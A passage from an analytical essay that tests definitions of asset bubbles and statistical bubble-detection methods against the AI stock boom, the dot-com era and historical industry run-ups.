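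Five years therefore looks like a sensible limit for houses, though it excludes a famous example. Excluding it is reasonable because the value of a house can change a great deal over 18 years. A buyer who made a reasonable forecast in 1990 could have been wrong about the 2000s without having overpaid. Borrowers also have time to repay debt during a slow decline, so it is less of a concern for a supervisor worried about crashes.

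### A rise and fall in which nobody was wrong

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how shares in a new technology could soar and crash even if investors never misjudged the available evidence. Their model economy has a large old sector and a tiny new one that tries out an invention. Nobody knows how productive the invention will be. Investors watch the small sector for eight years, then decide whether the whole economy should adopt the technology. Adoption is irreversible and uses up a tenth of the economy's capital, so they adopt only if they expect a large gain. Under the paper's main assumptions, they must expect yearly output per unit of capital to rise from about 12% to about 16%. At the start, the chance that they will come to expect this is about 2%.

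While the new sector is tiny, its failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth. Investors can spread such a risk across many holdings, so they demand little extra return. Uncertainty also raises share prices, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. A company that is equally likely to be worth 200 or 50 is worth 125 on average, more than one that is certain to be worth 100.

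Good results push the price up because investors expect more profit. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will switch to the technology, after which a disappointment would hurt everyone at once and nobody could escape it by holding other shares. Investors want a higher return for that kind of risk, so they discount future income at a higher rate. At first the higher expected profits have the larger effect and the price rises, but as adoption approaches, the higher discount rate outweighs them and the price falls.

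The AI developer from the earlier examples, with income of 20 billion dollars next year, is worth 500 billion at a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%. Good news raises expected growth to 8%, and the value doubles to 1,000 billion. The technology then spreads through the economy, investors raise the discount rate to 13%, and the value drops to 400 billion. The price matches the value throughout, so it doubles and then falls by 60% without the company ever being mispriced.

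In Pástor and Veronesi's equations, the effect of uncertainty on the price appears as a multiplier. At the moment of decision it is

exp(½*A*²*σ*²) if the technology stays small, and exp(½*A*²*σ*²(1 − 2*γ*)) if the economy adopts it.

Here *σ* is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, *A* reflects how many years the gain has to accumulate, and *γ* measures how strongly investors dislike risk. The paper's assumptions imply that *A* is about 18.2 and *σ* about 3.5 percentage points, with *γ* = 4. The multiplier is then about 1.22 without adoption and 0.25 with it. For a borderline technology, the shares are worth about 80% less after adoption than after rejection, although expected profits are almost the same.

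In Pástor and Veronesi's model, no investor ever expects the crash. They simulated 50,000 possible histories, and across all of them investors earned, on average, the return they had expected. The rise and fall in prices appears when one looks only at the few histories in which the economy adopted the technology. Historians make the same selection when they study railways and the internet and ignore inventions that never caught on. If this is right, an observer can recognise the pattern afterwards but could not have profited from predicting it.

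The evidence partly fits the theory. The Nasdaq share index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the rest of the market, doubled between 1997 and 2002, as one would expect if the internet's risks were spreading to the whole economy. American railway shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%, and the railways' beta had also risen sharply. However, the railway price index drifted downwards over the period as a whole, so it is better evidence for the fall than for the rise. Pástor and Veronesi also date the adoption of each technology partly from these market movements, which makes a good fit less impressive. They concede that their model cannot explain why companies in the 1990s laid so much optical fibre that nobody used, and that irrationality may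 have contributed to the boom. The dot-com investors may therefore have made mistakes, even though the theory shows that a crash alone doesn't prove it.

AI shares could follow the same path. Wang and Chen, who draw on this theory, note that AI profits may depend on economy-wide conditions such as energy prices and expectations about productivity. If most workplaces come to rely on AI, AI shares might crash partly because the technology has succeeded.

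A defender of Lind would say that Pástor and Veronesi have explained why a bubble occurred, not shown that there wasn't one. They themselves write of "bubbles" in share prices that are visible only in hindsight.

### Wars, interest rates and new laws

Prices can also rise for good reasons and then crash because of an event outside the market. A company might be worth 500 billion dollars, or 200 billion if a new law bans its main product. If investors correctly put the chance of the law at one in ten, they should pay 470 billion. If the law then passes, the shares fall by 57%, even though nobody overpaid. Interest rates can have a similar effect. If a company's income grows at 6% a year, raising the discount rate from 10% to 14% halves the company's value.

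Neither company was in a bubble on a fundamentals-based definition, but both were on Lind's if their prices had risen steeply beforehand. Oust and Hrafnkelsson's longer dataset contains real examples. Amsterdam house prices rose 60% in the two years to 1939, then fell 55% by 1943, during the German occupation, which counts as a large bubble. French prices fell 80% between 1943 and 1948, but this counts as a small bubble because the earlier rise was more modest.

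Few people would call wartime Amsterdam a housing bubble. The rise was also only a partial recovery, because prices had fallen by 75% between 1934 and 1937 and at the 1939 "peak" were still 60% below their 1934 level. A defender of Lind could exclude this rise by requiring a peak to be higher than any price in the previous five years, which again needs only prices.

The war itself is harder to exclude. Researchers could leave out falls with an outside cause only by deciding what caused each one, which the definition is meant to avoid. Most crashes also have some outside trigger. Pástor and Veronesi recount that in 1857 grain prices were falling, British investors were withdrawing money from American banks, an embezzlement came to light at a trust company in Ohio, and the government lost a large amount of gold at sea. Interest rates had begun to rise months before the banking panic. No one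 can say with confidence whether the market would have fallen without these events.

Counting wartime falls distorts tests of warning signs. Signs such as loose lending standards may help predict a crash but not an invasion, so they will look less useful than they are if researchers test them against a list that includes invasions. The simplest remedy is to keep the definition and leave the war years out of the test.

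### Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon's shares fell 95% between December 1999 and October 2001, according to *Drawdowns and Recoveries* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025). Yet Amazon is now among the six companies that have created the most wealth for shareholders, out of roughly 28,600 listed in the United States since 1926. Nvidia's shares have fallen by more than half several times. They fell 90% between January and October 2002, according to Mauboussin, as quoted in The Acquirer's Multiple's *Michael Mauboussin* (2025). *Nvidia's Stock Plunged 90% Twice Before Becoming Most Valuable Company* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports a second 90% fall, in 2007–08, but that fall was closer to 85%. In October 2022 the shares were 66% below their peak, according to *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) — Price History*. Even so, 24/7 Wall St. puts the return from the start of 2000 to May 2026 at about 222,000%.

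It is hard to say whether Amazon was overpriced in 1999. An investor who bought at that year's peak and wanted 10% a year needed the price to multiply by about 11 by the end of 2024, and it multiplied by about 40. Judged by the outcome, the peak price was a bargain, and the mistake would be the price in October 2001, which was only a twentieth as high.

But nobody in 1999 could know that Amazon would be the one to succeed. Suppose an investor had put 100 dollars into each of twenty online shops, and nineteen had gone bankrupt while one multiplied by 40. The 2,000 dollars would have become 4,000 after 25 years, a return of less than 3% a year. The price of the group would have been too high even though the price of the winner was too low. Recoveries like Amazon's are also rare. Mauboussin and Callahan studied more than 6,500 American companies from 1985 to 2024 and found that only 16% of shares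 that fell 95% or more from a previous high ever regained it. The true percentage is lower, because the study leaves out companies that went bankrupt or that exchanges removed for cause.

A defender of Lind's definition can accept a later recovery, because the definition requires a price to fall but not to stay down. Amazon's shares can therefore have been in a bubble in 1999 even though the company was excellent. The crash also harmed some shareholders. Anyone who had borrowed half the value of their shares at the peak would have had to sell long before the recovery.

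However, these figures suggest a limit on how the definition can be used. The Irish Times' *The agony and the equity* (2025) reports from the same research that 93% of American shares halved at some stage. If a fall of 50% is enough, almost any company whose shares have risen steeply will eventually come close to meeting the definition. We would therefore learn little from applying the label to a single AI company. It is more informative for an index or a whole industry, where the failures of some companies partly offset the successes of others.

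### A pattern of prices or a mistake about value

Japan and wartime Amsterdam count against Lind's definition, because even someone who accepts that a bubble is a pattern of prices may doubt that Lind meant to include them. Adding a time limit would exclude Japan. The Amsterdam problem can only be partly fixed, because a real boom followed by an invasion would still count as a bubble. Nearly all individual shares halve in price at some point, which is also a problem for the definition, but more for its cut-offs than for the idea behind it.

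The disagreements over flat prices, new technologies and Amazon are different because one side asks whether the price rose and crashed, while the other asks whether buyers paid too much. Both can be right about the same market, and no cut-off will make them agree. Lind's definition cannot detect overpricing, but this is not a defect, because the definition is meant to describe only the path of prices.

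However, a definition of "bubble" that doesn't imply a mistake loses part of the word's usual meaning, since people usually use it to criticise investors and as a reason to sell. The commentary *Why policymakers might care about stock market bubbles* argues that the Federal Reserve should act against bubbles because high share prices mislead managers into unprofitable investment, and the cutbacks that follow can cause a recession. That argument applies only if the prices were wrong. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices crash just as hard without having misled anyone, and a central bank that held them down would only have made a good technology more expensive to develop.

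Commentators on AI may use "bubble" in one sense and draw conclusions from the other. If AI shares double and then halve, there will have been a bubble by Lind's definition, but it won't follow that investors were foolish or that the data centres were a waste. Anyone who adopts that definition needs a separate argument to show that the shares were overpriced.

Being unable to tell whether assets are overpriced matters less for financial stability. In *Bridging Between Policymakers' and Economists' Views on Bubbles*, Barlevy describes models in which prices swing widely without ever being too high, because assets pass between owners who differ in how well they can use them or how highly they value them. Barlevy also cites Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, who argued in 2002 that central banks should respond when asset prices and credit both grow rapidly, even if nobody can tell whether assets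 are overpriced. Frederic Mishkin, a former Federal Reserve governor, regards the 1990s technology boom as irrational but not very damaging to the economy in the long run, and thinks booms fed by borrowing are much more dangerous. If Mishkin is right, a bank supervisor should worry most about how much companies and investors have borrowed against AI shares and data centres.

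## Statistical tests that look for a bubble in prices before the fall

Under Lind's definition, a price rise counts as a bubble only after the price has fallen, so a supervisor who wants to limit borrowing before a crash cannot use it. Econometricians, physicists and mathematicians have proposed ways to recognise a bubble earlier, from how the price rises. Their methods do not require a forecast of a company's profits, which makes them attractive for AI. But each relies on an assumption about how prices move without a bubble, and can give false positives if that assumption is wrong.

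### The PSY test

The best-known method is the PSY test, which Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015. According to *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), central banks around the world use it to monitor markets, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies it to house prices in its international database.

The test assumes that the bubble component of a price must grow at investors' required return, so a larger bubble must gain more each year. It also assumes that fundamental value follows a random walk with drift, rising by the same average percentage whatever its level, plus or minus the effect of unpredictable news. The test classifies a price as explosive if it grows faster the higher it gets, and users usually take that as the sign of a bubble.

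Let *y*ₜ be the logarithm of the price in month *t*, and Δ*y*ₜ its change since the month before. The researcher estimates

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *β* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*₁ Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *u*ₜ,

where the *γ* terms allow for short-run momentum and *u*ₜ is the month's news. If *β* is zero, growth does not depend on the price level, and the price is a random walk. If *β* is negative, a high price tends to fall back. If *β* is positive, the price is explosive. With *β* = 0.05, for example, a price that grows 2% a month at 100 dollars will grow 4% a month at 150 and about 5.5% at 200. The logarithm matters because any steady percentage growth would look explosive in dollars.

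Economists have long used this regression, the Dickey-Fuller test, to look for negative values of *β*, but the PSY test looks only for positive ones. It divides the estimate of *β* by its standard error and checks whether the result is too large to be due to chance. Researchers set the threshold by simulating thousands of random walks, running the whole procedure on each, and finding the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

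One regression over a long history could easily miss a bubble that has burst, because the rise and fall together look like a price returning to its average. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore repeat the regression over many windows. For each end month, they try every start month that leaves a long enough window and keep the largest statistic. The largest value across all end months shows whether there was a bubble anywhere in the series. For a series of *T* months, the shortest window is a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√*T* of the series. With 611 months, that is 50 months, which gives about 158,000 windows.

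The same calculation dates the bubble, which starts in the first month whose statistic exceeds that month's critical value and ends when the statistic falls back below the critical value. Since each month's statistic uses only prices up to that month, a central bank can calculate it as the market rises.

Chen and colleagues ran the test on the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index from 1975 to 2005. The largest statistic was 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175. The test dated one bubble to May 1996 and another to the period from November 1999 to March 2000, when the index peaked, so a supervisor would have had about four months' notice of the main crash. They then extended the series to 2025. The largest statistic stayed the same, but the 5% critical value rose to 2.239 because a longer series has more windows in which a large statistic can occur by chance. Although the 1990s prices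 were unchanged, the dot-com bubble was now significant only at the 10% level, and the test no longer detected a bubble in May 1996.

### Power laws and local martingales

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues look for a more specific shape. In their log-periodic power law model, traders imitate one another, the risk of a crash grows, and those who stay in the market need ever faster gains to make up for it. The price accelerates towards a critical date *t*꜀, when a crash is most likely:

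ln *P* = *a* − *b*(*t*꜀ − *t*)ᵐ + *c*(*t*꜀ − *t*)ᵐ cos(*ω* ln(*t*꜀ − *t*) − *φ*),

with *b* positive and *m* between 0 and 1. Take *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, and leave out the cosine. The price then rises by about half between 36 and 16 months before the critical date, by half again in the next 12 months, and by half again in the last four. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as the date approaches, so that peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before it.

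The original model describes an asset that pays no dividends and has a fundamental value of zero, so its whole price is a bubble. Fitting the model to a profitable company's shares requires assuming that their fundamental value changes too slowly to cause the acceleration in price. Unlike the PSY test, the model gives a date for the crash, but its seven adjustable parameters mean it can fit many price series that do not end in one. Wang and Chen include it among their proposed checks on AI shares, along with a newer version that adds a measure of hype taken from text, and warn that it needs careful calibration. Grobys (2025) applied the model to the "Magnificent Seven", the large American technology companies Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. He treated policy interventions as outside shocks, which the model does not describe, so a change in policy could make any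 date it gives wrong.

Robert Jarrow and Philip Protter use volatility instead of growth. Their theory defines fundamental value as the expected discounted payoff, calculated with the risk-adjusted probabilities that market prices imply. If the price equals that value, it is what mathematicians call a martingale: after discounting, the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's. A price with a bubble is a strict local martingale, which resembles a fair bet over short periods but loses on average over longer ones. For a share that pays no dividends and whose volatility depends only on its price, there is a bubble exactly when

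∫ₐ^∞ *x* / *σ*(*x*)² d*x*

is finite, where *σ*(*x*) is the size of a typical dollar movement at price *x*. A share that typically moves 2% a day at every price has no bubble, because the integral is infinite. If the typical movement is 2% at 100 dollars, 2.8% at 200 and 4% at 400, and keeps growing in that way, the integral is finite and there is a bubble.

The method's weak point is the assumption that volatility keeps growing in that way. The integral includes prices far higher than any the share has reached, so the researcher has to guess how volatile the share would be at those prices. The method also treats volatility that rises with the price as evidence of a bubble, whereas Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, regard changing volatility as a source of false alarms. They cite work that applies Jarrow's approach to cryptocurrencies and option prices, but base their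 own test of AI shares on the same kind of regression as the PSY test.

### Results for AI shares

Two of the PSY test's inventors have applied it to the AI boom. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) tested the Nasdaq and the Magnificent Seven from January 2017 to January 2025, controlling for market and industry movements when they tested individual shares. They found bubbles in the index and all seven shares at some point in that period, and in all of these except Apple during the AI boom itself, from December 2022 to January 2025. Only Nvidia and Tesla, in 2017–2021, grew fast enough that they called the bubbles mildly explosive. The other estimates were very close to the boundary with a random walk. A later paper, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), describes the exuberance as concentrated in a few companies such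 as Nvidia, and warns that investors in index funds may be less diversified than they think.

Sarkar and Wells suspected that many such results come from volatility. The usual critical values assume that volatility stays constant. When a share becomes more volatile, a few large gains can push the statistic above the critical value without any lasting acceleration in the price. Sarkar and Wells derived critical values that allow for persistent changes in volatility and applied them to daily prices of the Magnificent Seven and five other companies in chips and AI software. Their method permits only one bubble per share, and all its windows begin at the start of the sample.

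For 2022–2026, Sarkar and Wells found bubbles in 6 of the 12 shares: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. A 2011 forerunner of the PSY test, which assumes constant volatility, found them in 11. For 2018–2020, the older test found bubbles in 10 of 11 shares, while theirs found one only in Tesla. The bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron all began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. Sarkar and Wells used a 10% significance level, so their test would still falsely detect a bubble in about one in ten shares whose prices followed a random walk. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals for how explosive each share was, only Micron's lay entirely within the explosive range.

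The table compares these results with those of Chen and colleagues, who ran the ordinary PSY test on each share's monthly prices from 1990, or from when the share was first listed, to March 2026.

| Asset | Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Bubble | None | Only in 1999–2000 |
| Alphabet | Bubble | From October 2025 | Bubble, at the 10% level |
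| Amazon | Bubble | None | None |
| Apple | None | None | None |
| Meta | Bubble | None | None |
| Microsoft | Bubble | None | Almost continuous, 2019–2026 |
| Nvidia | Bubble | Ended in 2024 | From January 2024 to the end of the data |
| Tesla | Bubble | None | July 2020 to December 2021 |

For the years of the AI boom, all three studies found a bubble in Nvidia and none in Apple, although Basele and colleagues found one in Apple before December 2022. The apparent agreement on Alphabet is doubtful, because the bubble that Sarkar and Wells found began nine months after Basele and colleagues' data ended.

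Dates vary just as much for the dot-com bubble, which everyone accepts was a bubble. Sarkar and Wells date its start in the Nasdaq to April 1995, while Chen and colleagues date the main episode from November 1999. Sarkar and Wells present the early date as an advantage, but a signal can come too early to be useful. At the bottom of the crash in 2002, the Nasdaq was back at its 1996 level, still higher than in April 1995, so an investor who sold on the signal would have done better to hold through the entire crash.

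### A bubble that ended while the price was still rising

Nvidia's shares rose from about 18 dollars in January 2023 to 147 in November 2024. Yet Sarkar and Wells date the end of the bubble to August 2024 in their charts and to September in their text. They call this end a "collapse", meaning that the test statistic fell below a threshold and stayed there for a month, which can happen without a fall in the price.

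Sarkar and Wells use the statistic *τ*(*δ* − 1), where *τ* is the number of trading days so far and *δ*, which equals 1 + *β*, measures how explosive the price has been. If a share stops accelerating, the estimate of *δ* falls towards 1, even if the price is still setting records. In the older model, the price returns close to its starting level when the bubble ends. Sarkar and Wells consider this unrealistic, so they model the price as a random walk that starts from its level at the end of the bubble.

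Sarkar and Wells use thresholds that make an early end to a bubble more likely. A bubble starts when the statistic exceeds ln(*n*)/10, where *n* is the number of trading days, and ends when it drops below ln(*n*)/2. After 650 trading days, roughly the period from the start of 2022 to August 2024, the thresholds are 0.65 and 3.2, so a statistic of 2 meets the conditions for both starting and ending a bubble. Sarkar and Wells argue that the end needs a separate threshold because the statistic should be much larger once a bubble is under way. That is reasonable, but their formula fits their simulations poorly. The simulated end threshold was 1.9 for 650 days and 1.0 for 700 days. Either value would probably have made the Nvidia bubble last longer.

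A statistical bubble is thus a period of accelerating prices, while a Lind bubble is a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall. A share that rises eightfold and then levels off has been through a statistical bubble but not a Lind bubble. A share that gains a steady 30% a year for five years and then halves meets Lind's definition, although its price growth was never explosive.

### A technology boom without a bubble

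The main objection to the PSY test concerns its assumption that fundamental value follows a random walk. Chen and colleagues argue that this fails during the spread of a major new technology, which is exactly when people most want to know whether there is a bubble. Suppose the technology adds *δ*ₜ to the growth of dividends in period *t* (a different quantity from Sarkar and Wells's *δ*), first a little, then more, then less as the technology matures. With a constant required return and no bubble, the logarithm of the price equals the logarithm of the dividend, plus a constant, plus

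*T*ₜ = *δ*ₜ₊₁ + *ρ* *δ*ₜ₊₂ + *ρ*² *δ*ₜ₊₃ + …,

where *ρ* is a discount factor slightly below 1. *T*ₜ is what investors pay today for growth that has not yet arrived.

Suppose investors learn that dividends will grow an extra 10% a year for ten years, starting ten years from now, and *ρ* is 0.95. The ratio of price to dividends immediately rises to 62% above normal, then to 86% after five years and 123% after ten, rising faster as the good years get closer. It then falls back to normal by year twenty. A chart of the ratio looks like a bubble inflating and bursting, although nobody overpaid. The price itself never falls, because dividends grow faster than the ratio shrinks. In Pástor and Veronesi's theory, a rising discount rate brings the price down as well, but the PSY test can give a false alarm even when the discount rate doesn't rise.

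To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues simulated prices over 300 periods, with a technology that spreads over 120 of them and no bubble. They ran 200 simulations for each strength of technology and tested at the 5% level, using either log prices with a straight-line trend removed or the price-to-dividend ratio. The second column below, which is not from their paper, compounds the extra growth to show how many times larger the technology eventually makes dividends.

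| Peak extra growth per period | Dividends multiplied by | False bubbles, log prices | False bubbles, price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 points | 3 | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 points | 11 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 8 points | 120 | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| 12 points | 1,300 | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| 15 points | 8,100 | 93.5% | 100% |

The paper's headline result, that the test falsely detects a bubble in 93% to 100% of samples without one, comes from the last row. Chen and colleagues consider a peak of 15 points realistic because the earnings of the Magnificent Seven grew by 30–50% in 2023–2024. But those were two exceptional years, while the simulated technology adds growth for 120 periods, until dividends are about 8,000 times what they would otherwise have been. No technology has raised a stock market's dividends that much. A technology that multiplied dividends by 11 would still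 be extraordinary, and it would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 9%.

In a further experiment, false alarms became more common when investors did not know how large the technology's effect would be and learned about it gradually. With a peak of 4 points, the false-alarm rate for the price-dividend ratio rose from 10% to as much as 29%. The objection is therefore sound in principle. A positive PSY result during a technology boom is weaker evidence of a bubble than its significance level implies, although the simulations do not show that nearly all such results are false.

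### Adjusting the test for technology

Chen and colleagues propose removing the effect of technology before testing. For years they assume had no bubble, they estimate how the Nasdaq moved with three measures of technology: investment in information technology, patent grants, and total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). They use that relationship to predict the index in later years, and run the PSY test on the gap between the actual and predicted index. In their simulations, where they knew the exact effect of technology, removing it brought the false-alarm rate back to 4.5% for log prices.

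For the AI boom, they estimated the relationship on 2006–2019 and applied it to 2020–2025. The statistic was −0.275, far below the 10% critical value of 1.810, so the test did not detect a bubble. The Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the predicted level, so by this estimate shares were cheap given technology investment and patenting. The result held when they dropped any one of the three measures and when they tried 121 different training periods. But when they added economic and financial variables, for a total of nine, the test was positive at the 10% level.

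The main difficulty is that a bubble can also raise the measures of technology. High share prices make it easier to pay for data centres, which count as IT investment. In the relationship for 2006–2019, 10% more IT investment justifies a Nasdaq about 23% higher, compared with only about 4% in the relationship that Chen and colleagues estimated for the dot-com era. If a bubble lifted the index by 30% and companies responded by spending 10% more on IT, adjusting for that investment with the 2006–2019 relationship would leave a gap of only about 6%. If they spent 13% more, there would be no gap. People who call AI a bubble often mean that companies are building too many data centres, but this test treats those data centres as a reason for high share prices.

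Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that if the adjusted test finds a bubble, the finding is fairly safe, but if it finds none, a bubble may be hidden in the technology measures. They looked for signs that share returns drove the measures during the boom and found none, though with fewer than 40 months of data they could easily have missed them. They also found that the relationship between technology and prices was unstable in both eras, which makes predictions from it less reliable.

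The unadjusted test also found no bubble in 2020–2025, so the Nasdaq result adds less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues recommend that central banks run both tests and treat a bubble that disappears after adjustment as a probable effect of technology. Their example is the AI rally, but the unadjusted test found a bubble only because the series included 1999–2000. The test also found no bubble when adjusted for industrial production or consumer sentiment, which have little to do with AI.

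Their results for single companies are a better test of the method, because the unadjusted test did find bubbles in those share prices. They predicted each share price from the company's revenue and research spending per share. With this adjustment, Nvidia's statistic fell from 4.155, far above the 1% critical value, to 1.531, which is not significant. The signals for Microsoft and Alphabet also disappeared, while Tesla's bubble of 2020–2021 remained. This means Nvidia's share price rose roughly in line with its sales. But if the AI spending behind those sales proves temporary, the adjustment will have treated a passing boom in revenue as lasting value.

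### Why two PSY tests of the Nasdaq disagree

Basele and colleagues found a bubble in the Nasdaq during the AI boom, but Chen and colleagues found none with the same unadjusted test. The clearest difference is that Basele and colleagues tested eight years of data, while Chen and colleagues tested 51. A longer series raises the critical value. In Chen and colleagues' tables, the 10% critical value is 1.996 for 611 months, compared with 1.747 for the 167 months of Meta's history.

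A long series also raises the minimum window length, in their case to 50 months. The Nasdaq's rally began in October 2022, so by December 2025 it had lasted 38 months. Every window that ended during the rally therefore included earlier months, with part or all of the 2022 slump. A fall followed by a recovery does not look explosive. For eight years of monthly data, the same formula would allow windows of about 19 months, short enough to fit inside the rally.

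Neither choice is wrong. The long series can be used to test whether the AI rally stands out against half a century of prices, and the short one to test whether it stands out against the years just before it. But length cannot fully explain the disagreements, because Sarkar and Wells used a short series, 2020–2026, and also found no bubble in the index.

### A bubble and an omitted fundamental

Robert Flood and Peter Garber, who published one of the first statistical tests for bubbles in 1980, recognised that a researcher whose model leaves out a fundamental can mistake its effect on prices for a bubble. Suppose investors expect a company to pay 100 dollars per share in ten years, and the researcher does not know about it. At a required return of 10% a year, the expected payment adds 38.55 dollars to the share price today, 62.09 dollars in five years and 100 dollars when it falls due. A rational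 bubble that starts at 38.55 dollars also has to grow by 10% a year for as long as it survives, so it would add the same amount to the price throughout the ten years. If the company then cancels the payment, the price drops by 100 dollars, just as it would if the bubble burst.

The equations of Chen and colleagues give the same result. Until the extra growth begins, *T*ₜ increases by a factor of 1/*ρ* each period, the same rate at which their bubble component must grow. Investors who expect most of AI's profits to arrive in the 2030s would therefore bid up prices in the 2020s along the same path as a bubble. Better critical values cannot distinguish the two cases, because they only make it more certain that the price is accelerating.

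A researcher can use these tests to identify a bubble only by assuming something about fundamentals, and other researchers can reject that assumption. In a 2008 review of tests for bubbles in share prices, Refet Gürkaynak concluded that for every study that found a bubble, another explained the same data equally well without one. Similarly, Basele and colleagues found a bubble in Nvidia's share price, while Chen and colleagues explained much the same rise by revenue and research spending.

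## How often steep rises have ended in crashes

In his Nobel lecture, Fama defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018, *Bubbles for Fama*). He does not accept that a price must have been in a bubble because it rose and then fell. To explain why the shape of a chart does not persuade him, he describes a Stanford experiment in which professors picked out bubbles in charts of what they took to be agricultural prices, then learned that the data were random (CIO, *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama*).

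Lind's warning signs have the same problem. In an efficient market, investors would sell as soon as they saw a public sign that reliably predicted a fall, so the price would drop at once and the sign would stop working. But a sign can indicate a higher probability of a crash without the shares being a bad investment on average. Investors in the rational bubble described earlier, for instance, earn 10% a year on average despite the risk that it vanishes. For this reason, Engsted (2014) argues in *Fama on bubbles* that Fama's evidence, the lack of predictable declines, cannot rule out rational bubbles.

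It therefore helps to measure how often steep rises ended in crashes separately from how much investors earned on average if they held on.

### Industries that doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You sorted American shares into 48 industries and looked for run-ups between 1928 and 2012. An industry qualified if it returned at least 100% over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period. It also had to return at least 50% over five years, which excludes most recoveries from a slump. They dated each run-up to the first month the industry qualified, and ignored any further run-up in that industry for two years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after that date.

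Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 crashed. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of crashing. The table shows their results by size of run-up, including those for sectors of foreign stock markets from 1987 to 2012. Returns are averages over the following two years, relative to the local market.

| Minimum two-year rise | US run-ups | Crashed | Later return | Foreign run-ups | Crashed | Later return |
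|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% | 237 | 36% | 5% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% | 153 | 42% | 4% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | -14% | 74 | 53% | -6% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | -10% | 51 | 67% | -14% |
| Any two years | | 14% | 4% | | 24% | 5% |

In both samples, larger run-ups were more often followed by crashes. A doubling in price nearly quadrupled the chance of a crash in the United States and roughly doubled it abroad. Greenwood and colleagues call a crash "nearly certain" after a rise of 150%, which is too strong, since three of the 15 American industries and a third of the foreign sectors that rose that much did not crash.

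Volatile industries crash more often, but that explains little of the result. Among industries with similar volatility, those that had doubled were still much more likely to crash. The chance of a further boom did not increase. Only seven of the 40 industries beat Treasury bills by 40 points or more over the next two years. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a crash could begin from any later peak, whereas a boom counted only if the gain lasted to the end of the two years. Computer hardware shares more than doubled after March 1999 and then lost 68%, so they count as a crash but not as a boom.

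### Why average returns stayed ordinary

The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years, and the 19 that did not crash gained an average of 46%, so the average return across all 40 was about zero. An investor who sold every industry that doubled would have avoided the dot-com crash but also missed the further 128% gain in software shares after August 1978.

Many of the crashes also started from a much higher price. On average, the industries that crashed peaked six months after they first met the criteria in Greenwood and colleagues' rule, and gained 30% over those six months. A price that rises from 100 to 130 and then falls by 40% ends at 78, a loss of 22% for someone who held throughout. Shares in precious metals companies rose by 108% from their December 1979 level before crashing, and were still 9% above that level at the end of the two years. Anyone who bet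 against them at the start would probably have been ruined before the crash.

Greenwood and colleagues conclude that Fama is mostly right about average returns, but that depends on the comparison. After these run-ups, the industries did as well as the market, but the market itself did badly, and the industries returned 10 points less than Treasury bills over two years. American industries normally beat Treasury bills by 21 points over such a period. Greenwood and colleagues tested whether the return relative to Treasury bills differed from zero and found no significant difference. But it was 31 points below the usual return, almost three times the standard error that their figures imply. On average, an investor would have gained nothing by switching from the industry into other shares, but would have gained by switching into Treasury bills.

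### Features that separated the crashes from the rest

Greenwood and colleagues then compared the industries that crashed with those that did not, at the point when each run-up qualified. Of the eleven features they tested, six showed statistically significant differences after correction for multiple testing.

| Feature | Crashed | Did not crash | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 points | -3 points | Prices |
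| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points | Prices |
| Extra gains among younger companies | +5 points | -2 points | Prices and listing dates |
| Companies that had issued at least 5% new shares in a year | 34% | 22% | Share counts |
| Shiller price-earnings ratio of the whole market | 25 | 19 | Prices and earnings |
| Book value divided by market value | 0.29 | 0.44 | Prices and accounts |

Only the first two come from prices alone. The volatility rank compares the industry's shares with all other shares, so a rise of 9 points means the industry became more volatile relative to the rest of the market. Acceleration is the two-year return minus the return in the first of those years. An index that goes from 100 to 110 and then to 200 has an acceleration of 90 points, while one that goes from 100 to 180 and then 200 has only 20.

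Acceleration was the only feature to pass the strictest correction in the American data, and it passed abroad too. But it may be little more than another measure of the size of the run-up. The industries that crashed had gained 49% in the first year, and the others 51%. The whole difference in total gains came in the second year, so the industries with more acceleration had also risen more overall.

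Company age did not give a consistent signal. In the United States, the industries that crashed contained older companies than those that did not, while abroad they contained younger ones. In both samples, it mattered whether the younger companies within an industry had risen most. Trading volume, which many accounts of the dot-com years emphasise, was equally high in the industries that crashed and those that did not. Sales growth did not differ between them either, which is evidence against treating fast-growing AI revenue as protection against a crash.

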